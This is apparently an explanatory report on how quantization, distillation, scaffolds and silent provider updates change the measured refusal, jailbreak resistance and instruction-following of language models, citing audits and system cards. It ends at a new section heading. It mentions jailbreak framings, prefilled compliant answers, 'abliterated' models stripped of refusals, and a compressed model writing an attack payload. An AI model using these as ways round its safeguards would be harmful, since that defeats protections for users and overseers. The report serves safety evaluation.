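# How quantization, distillation and silent model updates change the tested safety behaviour of language models

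## What does a safety test establish, and what can change afterwards?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Before releasing a model, developers test its safety behaviour, meaning whether it declines harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it, answers harmless questions and obeys the business that deploys it. They publish the results in documents called system cards or model cards, which customers, regulators and researchers rely on.

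The model people use often differs from the one that was tested. Someone may have compressed the tested model to run on a cheaper machine, or trained a smaller model to imitate it. The company that serves it may have changed the model or the software around it and kept the name. To judge when an earlier test still describes the system in use, we first need to understand how a model comes to refuse requests.

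### From weights to a refusal

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it responds: a calculation with the weights gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. In the standard account, which *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) sets out briefly, the softmax function turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

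$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. *T* is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Near zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose that after a harmful request only two opening tokens have a realistic chance: "I", as in "I can't help with that", with a score of 2.0, and "Sure", with a score of 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the refusal opens the reply 73% of the time. If a small change to the weights narrows the gap between the scores from 1.0 to 0.4, that falls to 60%. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same change leaves "I" as the first token. But if "Sure" scores higher, the model complies every time.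 A small change to the weights can therefore leave most replies unchanged and completely reverse a few.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, a process that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines in an appendix. Refusal comes mostly from a later phase, post-training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, other models grade them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's earlier models learned a two-way choice between complying and refusing. GPT-5 learned to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that keeps to general information, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.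 The reward is the product of two grades between 0 and 1, helpfulness *h* and safety *s*:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply that scores 1 for helpfulness but clearly breaks the policy scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 1 × 0 = 0. A courteous refusal with useful pointers might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on plainly malicious ones. A model can therefore refuse less often than its predecessor and still be safer, so comparing versions by refusals alone can be misleading.

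There is evidence that learned refusal can depend largely on the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still attributes this dependence to most safety training methods. It is less clear how far it holds for models such as GPT-5, which reason about a written policy before they reply.

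### What a test counts

In a safety test, the tester sends the model a fixed set of prompts, a judge labels each reply, and the tester reports the share of replies with a given label. Four such measures are relevant here.

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. If a model receives 100 requests for letters meant to defraud pensioners and declines 92, its refusal rate is 92%.

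The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts for which the model provides what was asked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to circumvent refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. A crude example would be presenting the request for a fraudulent letter as a scene in a play. If 5 of 100 such prompts produce a usable letter, the attack success rate is 5%. The attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor help. Testers also report refusal rates on jailbreaks. On one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

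*Over-refusal* means declining harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, often because they resemble harmful ones. If a safety test contained only harmful requests, a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. The test set XSTest, one of four that *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure to detect over-refusal.

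In safety testing, *instruction-following* means obeying the operator's instructions. For example, a developer might tell an assistant that controls a computer to ask the user before making any payment, and the tester counts how often it asks. On OpenAI's version of this test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for general confirmations.

All of these rates depend on the choice of prompts. OpenAI builds its main benchmark around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 5% of the benchmark's prompts about sexual content, while OpenAI's simulation of real ChatGPT traffic forecast violations of that kind in 0.07% of turns.

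Safety test results also depend on the judge. Human annotators are slow, and rules that search for phrases like "I'm sorry" misread soft refusals and replies that open with a warning and then comply. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated that a keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Most testers therefore use another language model as the judge, but these judges also make mistakes, often in one direction. For *SARSteer* (2025), humans and a model judge labelled the same 500 replies. They disagreed on 46, and in 43 of those cases the judge labelled a reply unsafe that the humans considered safe. Overall, the judge labelled 45.2% of the replies unsafe, compared with 37.2% for the humans. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited standard judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and also found that they overestimate the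 success of attacks.

Disagreement between judges does not always affect the conclusion. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main one on only 85% to 91% of 467 replies to harmful requests. Yet the tested system's compliance rate on held-out harmful requests changed by at most 0.65 percentage points, whichever judge did the labelling. A consistent bias also does limited damage to a before-and-after comparison, since it inflates both numbers. The risk is that the changed model writes differently, for example by discussing the topic at greater length before declining, and that the judge's error rate changes with the style.

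### One configuration at a time

The weights and the *serving stack* together produce a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) list the stack's usual components in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. A system prompt, placed by the operator before the conversation, gives the model standing instructions. Retrieval adds documents to the text the model reads, and tools let it search the web or run code. Filters, often small models themselves, check requests and replies and can block them. Settings such as the temperature control how the software draws tokens, and a router decides which model or machine handles a request. The lowest layer is the serving code and the hardware, and even these can matter. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), for example, treats batching, which means processing several users' requests together,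 as a condition under which refusals need testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much a system prompt can affect safety test results. Anthropic tested the model through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt, and again with a near-final version of the system prompt for its consumer site, claude.ai. The single-request tests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

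| Claude Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Over-refusal | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Appropriate throughout long conversations on child safety | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Appropriate throughout long conversations on suicide and self-harm | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |

The share of harmful responses was less than half as large on claude.ai as on the bare API, and over-refusal was about five times as high, though still rare. The system prompt may not account for the whole difference, because the API figures pool runs with and without the model's extended reasoning, while the claude.ai figures include only runs with it. Either way, a business that builds on the bare API and quotes the claude.ai figures is citing results from a different configuration.

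Some test figures also leave out the filters that users of the full product would meet. OpenAI runs its main content tests without system-level safeguards, and Anthropic ran the Opus 5 tests above without its real-time probes. Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had identical weights, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them notes which configuration each evaluation used.

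Customers also wrap models in scaffolds, programs that split up a task and call the model several times. Gringras ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds barely changed the pooled results. The third, which divides a question among several calls and merges the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, but the effect varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items also gave results about 5 to 20 points apart on most benchmarks, though Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone. He concludes that each configuration needs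 its own test.

### Who changes a model, and why

Compression makes a model cheaper to run. The usual method is *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes, which requires a high-end graphics card, to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Sometimes the developer compresses the model, as OpenAI did when it released its open model gpt-oss in a 4-bit format. Often a third party converts the published weights, and users may never notice. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark for physics software, ran its local models through the popular program Ollama with default downloads, and every download whose format it recorded was a 4-bit build. Companies that host open models also compress them to save memory and serve more customers per chip. Abraham and Bucknall (2026),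 in *Silent Updates*, found that only one of seven hosts disclosed the precision at which it served each model.

*Distillation* trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and developers use it because it answers faster and costs less. The teacher's developer may distil it to fill out a product range, or an outsider may do so using the teacher's replies. The student has its own weights, so the teacher's test results do not automatically apply to it, even if the two models have similar names.

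Provider-side updates can touch any layer. Ristea and Mavroudis list maintenance, safety improvements, capacity management and staged rollouts as ordinary reasons for them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The model kept its name, but a biologist who had measured over-refusal in July would have had to measure it again. That change was public, whereas a *silent update* affects behaviour without any public link to a named version and date. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered a public way to confirm that the system answering an API call is the one described in the safety report.

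### Shift and churn

Published scores are a poor way to measure the effect of a model change, because the tests change too. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that it scores the latest versions of older models, so the figures can differ from those at launch. A better method is to give the old and new versions the same prompts, have the same judge label the responses, and compare the labels.

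There are two ways to do so. The *shift* is the difference in a rate between the versions. *Churn* is the share of prompts on which the two versions get different labels, whichever way they differ. Take ten harmful prompts, with R for a refusal and A for an answer:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | R | R | R | R | R | R | A | A | A | A |
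| New version | A | A | A | R | R | R | R | R | R | A |

Both versions refuse six prompts out of ten, so the shift is zero. But three labels have flipped each way, and churn is 60%. In general, if *a* prompts out of *n* go from refusal to answer and *b* go from answer to refusal, then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{b-a}{n}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{a+b}{n}$$

Churn is never smaller than the size of the shift, and it can be far larger. A deployer who looked only at the refusal rate would see no change and miss that the new version now answers prompts 1 to 3. If those three prompts concern the deployer's own field, the new version may be less safe for their use even though the average is unchanged.

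High churn does not prove damage either. At any temperature above zero, the same model can refuse a borderline prompt on one run and answer it on the next, and a judge can label two similar replies differently. Running the old version twice measures this noise, and only churn above that level is evidence that the change affected the model's behaviour.

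## How does quantization work, and how much does it change refusal?

Quantization is easier to study than the other changes because anyone can download an open model, compress it and give both copies the same prompts. But the results vary. Some 4-bit versions lose most of their refusals, many barely change, and some are vulnerable to fewer attacks than the original. The rounding used in quantization can produce any of these outcomes.

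### Rounding with a shared scale

Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number. Four bits allow only 16 different codes, so the quantizer (the program that compresses the model) splits the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and chooses one scale *s* for each group. In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, it divides each weight *w* by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number *q* between −8 and 7. When the model runs, the software multiplies back to get an approximate weight *ŵ*:

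$$q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q$$

The file then holds the small whole numbers and one scale per group. The scale must be large enough to fit the group's largest weight, so a single large weight makes the steps coarser for the rest of the group.

Suppose a group of four weights is 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. Dividing the largest by 7 gives a scale of 0.1. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives the whole numbers 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these by the scale gives restored weights of 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the smallest weight has become zero.

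A model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products. Suppose that these four weights produce the score of the token that opens a refusal, and that the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4:

$$\text{before: } 0.70 - 0.66 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.56$$

$$\text{after: } 0.70 - 0.60 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.40$$

Suppose also that the token that opens a compliant answer scores 0.46. Rounding would change that score too, but this example holds it fixed. The refusal token led by 0.10 before rounding and trails by 0.06 after it. Under greedy decoding, the model goes from always refusing this request to always answering it.

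The errors on the two middle weights cancel, since one adds 0.06 to the score and the other subtracts 0.06. The whole change comes from the smallest weight, which happened to be multiplied by the largest input. With other inputs, the same rounding would have raised the refusal's score. A real model adds up thousands of such terms, and most of the errors cancel in the same way. Rounding therefore usually leaves a refusal in place when its score has a wide lead, but it can change the outcome when the scores are close.

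### What GPTQ, AWQ, k-quants and MXFP4 do differently

A "4-bit" build uses slightly more than 4 bits per weight because it also has to store the scales. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) gives a figure of 4.5 bits for a common round-to-nearest format that stores a scale and an offset for each group of 64 weights. The other popular methods use a similar amount of space but choose the rounded values differently.

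GPTQ and AWQ both need calibration data, which is sample text that the quantizer runs through the model to measure the inputs the weights receive. GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to make up for the error so far. In the example, rounding −0.33 to −0.3 adds 0.06 to the score, so GPTQ would lower 0.12 and 0.04 slightly before rounding them. The adjustment is too small to change the result with only four weights, but over thousands of weights it keeps each layer's output closer to the original.

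AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, protects the weights that are multiplied by large inputs. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the exact product unchanged but makes the rounding error smaller. In the example, the weight 0.04 has the largest input. Doubling the weight gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1 instead of 0, and halving its input gives 2. The product is now 0.2 and the total is 0.60, so the refusal still ranks first. Both methods depend on calibration data, so the choice of sample text can affect safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) examines this effect.

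GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and Ollama downloads usually use it. Its k-quant formats give each small block of weights its own scale, and save space by storing these scales in a few bits each, relative to a further scale shared by a larger block. They also mix bit widths so that some sensitive parts of the model keep more precision. In the name Q4_K_M, "Q4" gives the nominal bit width, "K" marks a k-quant and "M" means the medium-sized mix. Kaya's Q4_K_M builds came to 5.00 bits per weight. K-quants don't need calibration data, but the quantizer can use it.

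MXFP4, the format in which OpenAI released gpt-oss, replaces the evenly spaced whole numbers with 4-bit floating-point numbers: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The levels are close together near zero, where most weights lie, and further apart for large values. Each group of 32 weights shares a scale that must be a power of two, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. With a scale of 1/8, the four weights in the example become 0.75, −0.375, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the refusal token scores 0.625, which is higher than in the original model.

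Three 4-bit methods produce scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.625 for the same refusal token, compared with an exact score of 0.56. Other weights and inputs would rank the methods differently, but the number of bits alone doesn't determine what happens to a borderline refusal.

### Builds that keep their quality and lose their refusals

People who publish or adopt compressed models mostly check whether the output is still good. They might measure accuracy on exam questions, or perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a reference text. Such averages can hide changes. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found that quantized models flip individual answers while their overall accuracy stays flat (churn without a shift, in the terms used above). Their result concerned right and wrong answers, and it left open whether a model could lose refusals while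 its quality score held steady.

Kadadekar (2026) tested this directly in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, using six open models from four families, with between 1 and 7 billion weights: two versions of Llama 3.2, two of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. Kadadekar compared a baseline version of each model with k-quant and other GGUF builds at up to six compression levels, and with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. The baseline was the 16-bit model where available, and otherwise the most precise version tested. This gave 51 combinations of model and format, made up of six baselines and 45 compressed builds.

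Every combination received the same 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality prompts covered tasks such as summarizing, answering questions and writing code. The main quality score was BERTScore, which uses a neural network to measure how similar a reply is to a reference answer. The safety prompts tested refusal of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. A build counts as *hidden-danger* if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 percentage points while its quality improves or stays within 2 points of the baseline. It is a near case if refusal falls by that much and quality drops by between 2 and 5 points.

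Kadadekar found nine hidden-danger builds and one near case:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
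| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are classed as "hidden-danger", meaning that they became less safe without a clear drop in quality. A team that tested safety only where quality looked doubtful could have approved all seven. A quality check would have caught the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost both quality and safety.

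The GGUF builds did much better. The next table shows each format's largest change in refusal rate, up or down, based on a judge model's labels, and how many of its builds failed Kadadekar's combined safety checks.

| Format | Builds | Hidden-danger | Largest change in judged refusal (points) | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 | 0 |
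| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 (and the near case) | 16.36 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.82 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.36 | 5 |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all use about 4 bits per weight. Judged refusal changed by no more than 3 points in any Q4_K_M build, but by more than 50 points in one AWQ build and one GPTQ build. Kadadekar still declines to call Q4_K_M safe in general, because one of the six Q4_K_M builds failed the wider checks.

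Kadadekar also tested whether quality and safety rise and fall together, by calculating each model's correlation across formats between every quality measure and every safety measure. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, rose together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three. These mixed signs are weaker evidence than they may seem, because each correlation rests on a handful of formats, and six models would nearly always produce a mixture of signs if quality and refusal were unrelated. They are still enough to rule out quality as a reliable guide to refusal in these models, as Kadadekar claims.

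The evidence is stronger for some of the ten flagged builds than for others. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments, puts the smallest safety effect they could reliably detect at 18.3 points. Five of the ten losses are smaller than that. The five larger losses are all in AWQ and GPTQ builds of three models with about 3 billion weights or fewer.

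The size of the change also depends on how refusal is measured. The first table shows losses in what Kadadekar calls direct refusal, while the second uses the judge's labels. By those labels, no Q3_K_S build moved by more than 8.18 points, so Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 13.64 points of direct refusal in that format, would not reach the 10-point threshold on judged refusal. For one build of Mistral 7B, the refusal rates from a phrase-matching rule and from the judge differed by 65 points. The largest losses appear on both measures, though. When Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 of the items, its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and all ten builds kept their classification.

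Two further points make it hard to blame the AWQ and GPTQ methods themselves. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through Ollama and made the AWQ and GPTQ builds with different software, so some of the gap between formats may come from the serving stack. It is also strange that rounding should raise the quality score of a 1-billion-weight model by 8 points. BERTScore may be responding to the style or length of the replies, in which case it overstates the gain in quality. A team relying on that score would still have seen an improvement.

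### A screen based on how refusals begin

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Kadadekar noticed that in the builds that lost refusals, the remaining refusals opened in more varied ways and ran longer. He turned this pattern into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), based on four features: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, the entropy (evenness) of the spread of openings, and the average length of a refusal.

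$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\varphi_i$$

Here *φᵢ* is the size of the change in feature *i* from the baseline, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study. The weight *wᵢ* is larger for features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. For the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build scored 0.43, and Kadadekar classes scores of 0.40 or more as high risk.

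With a cutoff of 0.10, the index put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group that contained none of the ten flagged builds. Sorting the builds by the change in refusal rate alone, with a low-risk group of about the same size, would have caught eight of the ten. Kadadekar refitted the index's weights 45 times, leaving out one build each time, and got the same result.

Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff after seeing all the builds, so this was not an independent test. Even without that problem, ten catches out of ten are compatible with a true catch rate as low as 72%. The index also requires a sample of both versions' replies to harmful requests. Collecting them is already much of the work of a safety test, so the screen mostly saves the effort of judging them. Kadadekar presents the screen as a way to decide which builds need testing most urgently, and warns that it has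 to be recalibrated for other models and software.

Kadadekar lists other limits of the study. The largest models tested have about 7 billion weights. Both judges are language models, and no humans checked the disagreements. All the tests are single-turn and in English, with fixed decoding settings.

### Other audits find smaller and less regular changes

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared methods on 1,067 English prompts that they had chosen because models often deflect them. They included QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded, and two methods, QuIP# and AQLM, that round several weights together to the nearest entry in a table. A judge model labelled the replies and agreed with human experts 92% of the time. These are the shares of replies that it considered safe:

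| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.06% | 84.82% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.50% | 83.13% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.25% | 76.38% |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.44% | 79.48% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.03% | 77.88% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.25% | 70.10% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. A 2-bit AQLM build of Llama was safer than a 4-bit QuIP# build, so using more bits did not guarantee a safer model. The audit has since grown to 66 quantized variants and six methods, and still no method is consistently the safest.

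Kharinaev and colleagues also had five linguists rate four versions of the Llama model. The linguists labelled 7.36% of the original's replies unsafe, against 7.77% for the 4-bit QUIK build and 13.45% for the 2-bit QuIP# build. With the 2-bit build, the share of gibberish and other errors also rose from 0.69% to 6.28%, so quantizing to 2 bits can make a model less safe and degrade its output in general.

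The same study shows that SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safe and unsafe conduct, can miss a loss of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to the original Llama model and to an "abliterated" copy, deliberately altered to remove its tendency to refuse. Both scored 73.90, but the linguists rated 90.59% of the original's replies as safe and only 58.67% of the abliterated copy's. A model can choose the safe answer on a test and still help with a harmful request, so an unchanged SafetyBench score after compression does not establish that the model still refuses.

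A larger experiment is more reassuring about 4-bit builds. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models from six families at 16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ precision, and at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations. In seven of the nine models, the attack success rate at 4 bits stayed the same or fell. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

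Temperature affected consistency more than quantization did. At a temperature of 1.0, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had changed little. They also tested whether compression and a high temperature together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The results ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 on an index where positive values indicate this extra damage. The two changes therefore seldom compound, and a deployer who makes both should mainly expect less predictable replies.

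These findings differ from Kadadekar's, even though both studies used 4-bit AWQ builds. The choice of models accounts for some of the difference. Kadadekar's largest losses were in models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and the one model that clearly failed in Prasad and Pal's study also had 3 billion. In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern when they wrote the beginning of a compliant answer into the model's turn and let GGUF builds continue it. Kaya reports that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

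The studies also measure different outcomes. Kadadekar's largest figures are for refusals, while Prasad and Pal report successful attacks. If a damaged model stops refusing but gives useless answers, its refusal rate falls but the attack success rate changes little. The attack success rate is more relevant to someone worried about misuse. A company whose assistant must visibly decline certain requests will also care about refusals.

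If a reasoning model's attack success rate falls after compression, the cause may be lost competence rather than stronger refusal, so judges should label failed attempts separately. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined compressed reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Under two jailbreaks that target this chain of thought, the compressed models often tried to comply and failed. Among the failures caused by quantization or pruning, 67% to 72% occurred in the early planning and first reasoning steps. Ordinary chat models showed no such jump in failed attempts, although the two jailbreaks were not designed for them.

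*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), on models for phones and other small devices, is more pessimistic, concluding that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". In its example, a model refuses a request at 16 bits but writes a complete attack payload at 4 bits, without a jailbreak. This shows that refusals can be lost, but not how often it happens. Prasad and Pal found equal or lower attack success in seven models, which is evidence against the claim that the damage is systematic.

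The evidence against pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, is somewhat stronger. An early comparison, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), favoured quantization. It also found that quantization could increase or decrease refusal, as Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues note in *Silent Alarm* (2026), and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. The 2026 work on small devices also found that pruning does more damage, but the amount again depended on the model. Gemma-2-2B-it lost at most 2% of its safety behaviour with a fifth of its weights removed.

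Together, these audits suggest that quantizing a well-aligned model with at least 7 billion weights to 4 bits usually changes refusal only slightly, and that the format's name doesn't predict whether refusal will rise or fall. Large losses of refusal are common enough in models with 3 billion weights or fewer, and in models of any size at 2 bits, that a deployer should expect to find some.

### What quality scores can catch

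Perplexity detects some broken builds but misses others. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small GGUF builds could still define rare words. In one unusable build, perplexity rose to about 2,400 times the baseline. Other builds kept a normal perplexity and still used rare words fluently, but could no longer define them. Q4_K_M held up for every build of a model with at least 1 billion weights except Unsloth's build of Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 5%. When two people publish builds of the same model under the same format name, only one build may have the fault.

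Refusal is a specific ability that, like those rare words, contributes little to an average over ordinary text. A single perplexity run is a sensible first check because it takes little compute and finds builds that are not worth testing further, but passing it is weak evidence that refusal is unchanged.

Exam-style tests can also miss the damage compression does. *UNICOMP*, by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, compared seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. A 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.36 on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, compared with 61.38 for the original model, but its score on competition mathematics problems fell from 30.20 to 19.80. Von Rad and colleagues also found, using safety, fairness and privacy tests, that models that kept their performance after compression did not necessarily stay reliable.

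### Instructions, other languages, agents and larger models

Most of the evidence so far concerns short English exchanges with small models. Deployers also need to know whether a compressed model still follows instructions, but there is less evidence on this. Von Rad and colleagues tested it with IFBench, which checks whether a reply meets precise requirements on its form or content.

| IFBench score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
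|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.33 | 30.00 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 28.33 | 30.00 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 25.33 | 27.33 |
| 8-bit SmoothQuant | 27.33 | 28.67 |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 20.67 | 25.33 |

SmoothQuant rounds the inputs to each layer as well as the weights. AWQ did not lower the score on this test, while GPTQ lowered it by about 3 points in both models. That is eight or nine replies out of roughly 300, which could easily be chance. Pruning lowered the score more than that in both models.

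IFBench tests whether a model follows requirements that a user might add to a question. It is weak evidence of whether a quantized assistant still follows an operator's standing rules, such as confirming with the user before making a payment, when the user pressures it to break them. Neither Kadadekar nor Kharinaev and colleagues tested this.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested English, Korean and Arabic versions of the same harmful prompts. Quantization reduced safety overall, especially outside English. Static methods, which fix their settings in advance from calibration data, were less stable than dynamic methods, which choose some settings as the model runs.

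General ability shows a similar gap in one of von Rad and colleagues' two main models. One GPTQ build of Llama 3.1 8B kept its English MMLU score, but its score on a version of the test in 14 languages fell from 56.00 to 49.33. For Qwen2.5 7B, the loss was only about 1 point. One plausible reason is that calibration text is often mostly English, so quantization best preserves the parts of the model that English inputs use. Good test results in English are not enough to show that a build is suitable for Korean or Arabic users.

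The omission of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, is more serious. Kadadekar's tests are single-turn, and Kharinaev and colleagues' prompts are standalone questions. Small changes could matter more for an agent because it makes many decisions. If a model skips a required confirmation in 1% of steps and its compressed build does so in 2%, a test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss the difference. Over a task with 50 such steps, the calculated chance of at least one skipped confirmation rises from 39% to 64%, assuming the steps are independent. Someone deploying a quantized agent would have to test the agent itself.

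Model size is another limit. Kadadekar warns against applying his results to models with 13 or 70 billion weights, let alone the largest commercial ones. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes tests on quantized models with up to 31 billion weights, but they concern bias rather than refusal. If the trend among small models continues, quantization should reduce refusal less in larger ones, but this is an extrapolation.

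In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou used 1,894 prompts to test refusal in eleven models with between 3.8 and 72 billion weights, but they quantized the key–value (KV) cache rather than the weights. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them as it writes. It can take up a lot of memory in long conversations, and companies that serve models often quantize it too. With a quantized cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The bit width at which refusal collapsed differed by as much as four bits between model families, so the researchers could not identify one bit width that was safe for all of them. According to Xu and colleagues, KV cache quantization is now a default in production serving software. A customer who has confirmed that a host runs the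 original 16-bit weights may therefore still be using a model with a quantized cache.

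## Why do quantized models shift in different directions, and can it be prevented?

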